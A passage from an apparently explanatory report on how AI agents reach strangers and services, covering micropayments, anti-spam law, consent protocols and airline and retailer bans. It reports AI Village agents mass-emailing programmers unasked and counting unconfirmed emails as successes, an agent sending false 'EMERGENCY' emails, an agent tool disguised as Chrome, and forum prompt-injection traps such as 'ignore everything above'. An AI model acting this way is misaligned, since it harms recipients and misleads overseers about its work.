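| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |

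Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments on Base went from an account to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked accounts, which might belong to one operator or to a legitimate platform that manages wallets for its customers. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service they could name. The true value of independent trade is between that figure and $20.3 million.

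Even genuine trade may not involve agents, because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The lower figure may be an undercount, because the stricter test behind it treats an agent that keeps buying from one service as a script.

Other figures also need care. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply an average of about 14 cents. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports 75 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days, which is hard to reconcile with Hodge's total of $52.7 million in about sixteen months. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in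 May 2026.

Fake payments are common for much the same reason as spam. Facilitators cover the blockchain fees, so people can make millions of payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or 0.26 cents each. At that rate, settling the hundredth-of-a-cent stamp that would have stopped the pharmacy campaign would cost 26 times as much as the stamp itself. Combining many small payments into one would reduce the fees. A Mastercard pilot does this with signed vouchers that sellers can redeem later, according to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026), but the service was not yet commercially available in October.

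Sellers have been quicker to offer paid access than agents have been to buy it. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 paid resources on Base in the protocol's main catalogue, but these had only 811 different recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Amazon added x402 to its web-delivery and firewall services in June, according to BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026), so websites that use them can charge automated visitors. Akamai, which also delivers websites, argues that publishers should charge AI crawlers this way instead of blocking them. It is unclear how much crawlers actually pay, and they have little reason to pay if they can copy the same text elsewhere for free.

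The clinic could use x402 to charge unknown agents a cent for a first message. Honest patients would not get the cent back unless the clinic also built a way to refund it. Patients without a digital wallet would need another way to reach the clinic, such as the telephone or a web form. Spammers would use that route too if it were cheaper, so the clinic would have to limit how many messages it accepts there.

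## How does an agent get permission to make contact, and who grants it?

In December 2025, the agents of AI Village upset several well-known programmers by thanking them. AI Village is a public experiment that gives ten AI models their own computers and email accounts and publishes what they do. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) is the project's own account, written mostly by a Claude model, and may contain errors. It reports that on December 22 staff told the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it.

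Two of the agents sent 35 thank-you emails on the first day. The agents counted each email as an act of kindness once they had carefully checked that it was sent. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and had one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Dan Abramov, a programmer, then wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to discuss it, and Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop."

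The account doesn't mention Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, whose furious public post made the case famous. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the email to Pike from the project's transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 got Pike's address from a public record of a code change, using a trick that reveals the author's email address, and sent him six paragraphs of praise. The message came from a genuine email account and named the model that wrote it, so an identity check would have given no reason to block it.

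On December 26 staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not written to them first, and soon extended the ban to GitHub comments and code contributions. Willison at first thought the project should have taken away the email accounts instead, then realised an agent with a browser could open a free one elsewhere. After an agent in another experiment sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes, Willison (2026) later argued that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders.

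Whether the thank-you notes were spam depends on the definition, and emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two. Spamhaus counts any unsolicited bulk email as spam, which would include the notes. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, focuses on deception, such as look-alike domains or multiple accounts used to get around sending limits, and the notes showed little sign of that.

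"Bulk" is also harder to recognise when a model writes each message separately, because each recipient sees a single personal email and can't tell how many other people the sender contacted. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in promotional emails that seem to come from a prompt to find 500 people and write each a customised note. *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* (JayJay) reports that two agents picked one comment out of a thread of more than a thousand, read the software firm's website, found an address and offered their services. Both agents said they were AI. Each account covers one person's inbox, so neither measures overall volume.

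### What anti-spam law covers

By default, anti-spam laws either let a business write to strangers until they object (opt-out) or require it to get their permission first (opt-in).

The United States has an opt-out system. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company send commercial email without prior consent if it accurately identifies itself and the nature of the message, gives a postal address, and offers a way to opt out. The company must honor an opt-out request within ten business days. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. Canada's law, in force since 2014, requires consent for commercial messages, but a recent purchase can imply it. Publishing a business address can also imply consent if the owner hasn't said they don't want unsolicited messages and the message concerns their work.

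| Message | United States | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's assistant asks a clinic for an appointment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, as an inquiry about the clinic's business |
| An agent offers a stranger marketing help | Allowed until the stranger objects | Needs consent if the stranger is an individual, and rules for companies vary by country | Needs express or implied consent |
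| An agent asks for permission to send offers | Treated like an offer | Regulators may treat it as marketing | Is itself a commercial message, so it needs consent |
| An agent thanks a programmer and sells nothing | Outside the Act | Outside the marketing rules, though data protection law may cover the collected address | Outside the law |

None of these laws depends on whether a person or a model chose the recipient. Software can't be liable, so responsibility falls on somebody behind it. Canada's wording fits agents most easily because it covers anyone who causes or permits a message to be sent. The American Act covers whoever initiates a message or induces another person to send it. An operator who gives an agent a mailbox and tells it to find customers would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover them. An operator who only told an agent to raise money, and never thought of email,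 would have a better argument, but courts haven't settled the question.

A law against unwanted contact can also be enforced only against senders the authorities can identify and reach. In *SIP Spam*, a study of unwanted internet calls published as RFC 5039, Rosenberg and Jennings (2008) judged the US do-not-call list effective because most telemarketers were in the country and their calls were traceable. They expected internet spam to come from abroad, and suggested refusing senders whose legal entity is beyond the courts' reach. A clinic could apply that rule if agents carried a credential naming their operator and its country, but the rule would also turn away a foreign patient's home-built assistant.

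### The introduction problem

In RFC 5039, Rosenberg and Jennings call the first-contact problem the "introduction problem". They were writing about SIP, the protocol that sets up many internet calls and also carries instant messages. They started from the allowlist, or white list, which names the senders a recipient has agreed to hear from. A spammer can escape a blocklist by changing names, but a new name won't get past an allowlist. Allowlists depend on strong authentication, though, and a hijacked computer can still spam everyone who has listed its owner.

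Allowlists worked very well on the instant-messaging services of the time, partly because users already kept one in the form of a buddy list. The hard part is meeting someone for the first time and deciding whether to add them to the list.

Those services solved it with consent requests. If Bob writes to Alice and isn't on her list, the service holds his message and notifies her that he wants to talk, and she accepts or refuses. Rosenberg and Jennings warned that the requests could become the new spam. A spammer can put the pitch in the sender's name, so Alice gets a contact request from "please-buy-my-product". Even so, the request contains far less text than a full message, and filters can check the name.

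Alice may also be unable to judge an honest request, because a name doesn't tell her whether Bob is a spammer or an old friend from high school. Rosenberg and Jennings suggested letting him send one introduction of at most 200 words. They conceded that this might be enough for a spammer, and concluded that consent requests help but don't fully solve the problem.

The 200 words are more dangerous for an agent, since a planted instruction can fit into one sentence. A clinic could instead accept requests that consist only of fixed fields: the domain that signed the request, a purpose chosen from a short list, the type of principal, and an expiry date. Ordinary code could check these fields, and no free text would reach the model until the clinic had accepted the request. However, the list of purposes might not cover someone with an unusual reason for writing.

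### How the consent framework for calls works

*A Framework for Consent-Based Communications in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Rosenberg, Camarillo and Willis, 2008), published as RFC 5360, describes in detail the exchange of requests and answers for relays, which are servers that forward a message to other addresses. Suppose a hospital's referral list forwards each message to every clinic on it, and the list's administrator wants to add a clinic.

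1. The administrator asks the relay to add the clinic's address. The relay accepts only one address per request, so that nobody can make it send thousands of messages with a single command.
2. The relay marks the address as pending and forwards nothing to it yet.
3. It sends the clinic a permission document, which names who may send, the list's address and the clinic's address. The document includes one link for granting permission and another for denying it, and a plain-language version comes with it.
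4. If the clinic is offline, its own server can store the document until it returns.
5. The clinic uses one of the links. The relay checks that the answer came from the clinic, either through a signed identity or because the link contains a random string that nobody else could easily guess.
6. If the answer is yes, the relay adds the clinic and tells the administrator.

The clinic can withdraw its permission at any time by using the link for denying it. If it has lost the link, it can request a new one from an address included in later messages from the list. Rosenberg and colleagues also recommend that relays periodically ask recipients to renew their permission and remove those who don't answer.

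A forum or directory that forwards strangers' messages to agents could use these steps almost unchanged. They don't protect the clinic from somebody who already knows its direct address and doesn't need a relay. RFC 5039 therefore describes the framework as a way to manage an allowlist, not as a remedy for spam.

Agents would also need a safer kind of permission link. RFC 5360 lets a recipient grant permission by opening a web address. Mail scanners check links by opening them, and many agents also open links automatically, so either could grant permission by accident. Email's one-click unsubscribe, standardised in 2017, avoids this. The sender puts a web address in a header covered by its DKIM signature, and the mail program shows the reader a button. Pressing the button sends an HTTP POST request, which a scanner that only fetches pages won't send.

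### Allowlists, contact requests and unsubscribing

The methods differ in what a stranger can deliver before the recipient has decided anything:

| Method | What a stranger can deliver | What the recipient has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Nothing | Add each sender | Wanted strangers can't get through |
| Contact request | A short request | Answer each request | The requests can become spam |
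| One-click unsubscribe | The whole message | Object to each sender | Relies on the sender to stop |
| Limited-use address | Nothing, unless the recipient has given out an address | Issue addresses and cancel abused ones | The first address has to reach the stranger somehow |

Unsubscribing, which Gmail requires bulk marketers to offer, stops further messages from senders who care about their reputation, but it can't limit the number of senders. If 100,000 firms each have an agent write to a clinic once and stop when told, the clinic still receives 100,000 messages, even though every firm has behaved properly.

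Rosenberg and Jennings describe limited-use addresses, where a user gives every correspondent a different address and cancels any that attracts spam. This is tedious for people but easy for software, which can keep ten thousand addresses. The clinic could print a code on each appointment letter, and the patient's assistant would use it to reach the clinic. If spam began arriving under one code, the clinic would cancel it and send that patient another. This would not help new patients contact the clinic, because they would not have a code yet.

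The A2A protocol covers only part of this. The clinic's agent card can require credentials, and its server can then refuse callers without them before any message reaches a model. The two parties must arrange those credentials beforehand, outside the protocol. Once a message has arrived, the clinic's agent can mark the task as "rejected", but the caller can immediately submit another. A2A defines no contact request and no "do not write again" instruction that the caller's software must record. In practice, the clinic withdraws consent by cancelling the caller's credential, which it can do only if its card requires one.

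### Agreeing on somebody else's behalf

When an agent accepts a contact request, it decides who may reach its principal. Principals could authorise this in the limited grants they can sign for their agents, for instance "accept requests from licensed clinics about existing appointments". Since about 2000, US law has recognised contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the agent's act can be attributed to the person it binds. EU data protection law is stricter, requiring consent to the use of personal data to be specific, informed and unambiguous. It's debatable whether a standing instruction to an agent meets that test.

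An agent can't vouch for things that only its principal knows. United Airlines gives the example of check-in, when passengers must confirm that their bags, which the assistant has never seen, contain no explosives or other banned items.

According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, using an agent on United's site counts as acceptance of the airline's terms by the user, by whoever runs the agent and by the person it acts for. An assistant that opens the site to compare fares may therefore commit that person to terms that neither of them has read.

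People who get repeated permission requests start approving them without reading them. A model doesn't get tired, but one that makes occasional mistakes will probably accept a bad sender who keeps asking. The clinic should therefore record refusals in ordinary code, treat silence as a refusal, and make a refused sender wait before asking again.

The refusal also has to bind the sender's operator or principal, not just a single agent. A new copy of an agent doesn't know what people told earlier copies, so the operator needs one list of refusals that all its agents check before writing to anyone. The AI Village agents seem to have responded well when they got no reply. After the complaints, they built a web form where people could ask for help, wrote to staff for approval, and left notes for the next day when none came.

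### When a whole service refuses agents

Websites must decide whether to admit their customers' agents, and companies have made opposite choices. United announced on November 11, 2026 that no outside agent may search, book or buy on its site or app without the airline's written permission. Search Engine Journal reports that the ban covers supervised assistants and agent features built into browsers, but not search-engine indexing, ordinary browsers or assistive technology. United says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice, except those made before the ban. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* adds that the ban applies even when travellers share their own login with an agent.

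United's stated reasons for the ban are leaked credentials, unintended purchases and federal rules such as the one on check-in. It also has commercial reasons. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "another middleman". The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt points out that flight searches cost airlines money (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

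| Company | Position on customers' agents |
|---|---|
| United | Banned without written permission |
| Delta | Supports some interactions if the assistant authenticates itself, and holds the passenger responsible |
| American | Says some AI tools can already help people buy tickets, watches automated traffic and may block it |
| Southwest | Offers flight search inside ChatGPT, with payment on its own site |
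| Amazon | Blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse |
| Walmart | Formed a partnership with Muse |

news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* reports the positions of Delta and American, and CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports those of Amazon and Walmart. Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* covers an interview in which Bastian, Delta's chief executive, explained his airline's position more fully. He said that Delta can identify agents when they arrive, but "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Delta would allow an agent to do only what the airline knows Lisa wants, such as checking in for a flight. United also uses check-in as an example, but of a legal risk.

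Few customers are affected so far. Bastian called the volumes modest, and Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports Uber's figures for the week of Halloween, when agents ordered 500 deliveries and four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries, or about one in 635,000.

United hasn't explained how it recognises an agent, so it is unclear how it will enforce its ban. An assistant that works through its owner's browser can look much like the owner.

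One of Amazon's complaints against Perplexity, an AI search company, is that it disguised its Comet browser, which can shop in a customer's account, as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that it broke a US computer-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on August 4. The judges held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon under the law, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

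The ruling that lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. The lawsuit continues, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The ruling is therefore narrower than Rijo (2026) suggests in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, which concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. A site can also refuse a connection without any statute, or enforce its terms against the customer. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, it relied on conditions of use that bind the shopper, not Meta. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, a dispute over an agent is between the shop and its own customer, and shops may be slow to take customers to court.

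The oldest way for a site to state its wishes to software is robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors should stay out of which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the file names crawlers one by one. Search Engine Journal found that United's file named no AI agents three days after the ban, and that personal agents such as Muse publish no name that a rule could use. A newer IETF effort, AIPREF, mainly covers what AI companies may do with a site's content, such as training on it, so it wouldn't tell an assistant whether it may book a flight. An agent trying to respect United's wishes therefore has to read the legal terms, which it may already have broken by the time it reads them.

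### Two agents write to a security expert

In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two letters from senders who described themselves as autonomous agents. He called the letters "vaguely coherent" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). Everything in them is the senders' own account, and a person could have written or steered either one.

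The first letter, signed "Tenner", says its author had a rented server, a digital wallet with $4.75 in it and 24 hours to reach $10, and that it must never claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Tenner reports that no identity check stopped it in twenty hours because CAPTCHAs, blocks on data-centre addresses, rules against new accounts and slow payouts stopped it first. It says it declared itself an AI in everything it posted and got the same refusal as bots that didn't disclose what they were. It concludes, "Every incentive in that design points toward concealment."

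The point about incentives holds even if some details are wrong. JayJay could dismiss the two sales agents at once because they admitted what they were. Agents can now identify themselves to websites by signing their web requests, but signing is only worthwhile if the site treats signed agents better than unsigned ones. Delta's offer to authenticated assistants does this. United's terms treat honest and disguised agents alike, so agents have a reason to disguise themselves, which makes them harder to catch.

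Tenner also ran its own mail server without buying a domain. Providers including Google and Protonmail accepted six of its seven emails. A small hosting company refused the seventh because Tenner's address had no reverse DNS record. This record links a network address to a name, and only the owner of the address block can create it. Tenner concluded that it could send mail only because large providers were lenient. Seven emails are a small sample, and a provider can accept a message and then put it in the spam folder. In its published rules, Google also asks every sender for a reverse record, so its leniency may not extend beyond a handful of messages.

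The other letter, by contrast, had to go through another provider, because its author's own server address couldn't deliver to most mail providers. It describes a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Its author reports probing 497 forums, of which 477 responded and 257 required an application to join. Eight of those 257 application forms (3.1%) contained an instruction meant for bots. The largest of these eight forums, with 58,455 users, tells bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24 + 24. Another uses 59 invisible characters to tell the applicant to list "safety" as an interest.

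These traps are prompt injections used to screen applicants. The letter acknowledges that they catch only naive models and that a script could check the answer in only three of the eight cases. The traps will become useless as agents get better at resisting injection, which agents need to do for their own safety. Until then, they block honest assistants filling in the form for their owners as well as spammers' agents. The forums are entitled to do that, since several want no AI-written applications at all.

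### Who ends up deciding

A clinic or small forum can't evaluate every agent that contacts it, so it will tend to rely on a larger company to do so. Rosenberg and Jennings considered designing internet calling around such companies from the start. Every local provider would connect to one of a few central providers, which would charge for each message and hold one another to strict contracts. Spamming would then cost money without any payments between individuals. They noted that the telephone network worked this way and had little spam compared with email. But they also reported that the designers of SIP, the internet calling protocol, had deliberately avoided central providers because such structures would bring back the complexity and monopolies that SIP was meant to remove.

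The telephone half of that argument now looks weak. Robocalls spread when calling became cheap, even though the network still depends on a limited number of carriers, and regulators are now trying to cut off the carriers that let them in. Any gatekeeper paid for the traffic it admits, as these carriers are, has a reason not to screen that traffic closely.

Email provides better evidence in favor of gatekeepers. DMARC had been available for years before Google and Yahoo made it a condition for bulk senders in 2024, and millions of domains published new records within weeks. No standards body could have achieved that. But the concentration of email among a few large providers also lets them refuse mail for reasons that the sender can't see or appeal. Mailing lists had to start rewriting legitimate messages after large providers adopted reject policies. If the second letter to Schneier is accurate,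 somebody who runs a mail server alone may now need a larger company's help to get mail delivered at all.

Google at least publishes its conditions, the strictest of which apply only to bulk senders, and anyone can meet them without knowing someone at Google. United asks for individual written permission, but its announcement names no criteria, and it had no outside agents as partners at the time of the ban. A large AI company may be able to negotiate access, but a person with a home-built assistant has nobody to negotiate with. The company that decides may also compete with those it refuses. Perplexity argues that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at its advertisements, and that may be partly right even if Amazon's security concerns are genuine.

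Gatekeepers could publish their conditions for contact, such as a signed identity, a limited grant, a daily cap for each principal or a returnable deposit for first contact. Small operators could then get in on the same terms as large ones, and gatekeepers could still exclude those who break the conditions. Airlines face some pressure to be reasonable, because travellers who dislike United's rule can fly with Delta. The pressure is weaker on a firm like Cloudflare, because a clinic's patients don't choose who delivers its website. If such a firm refused unknown agents by default, most clinics would probably never change the setting, and patients with unrecognised assistants would have to phone instead.
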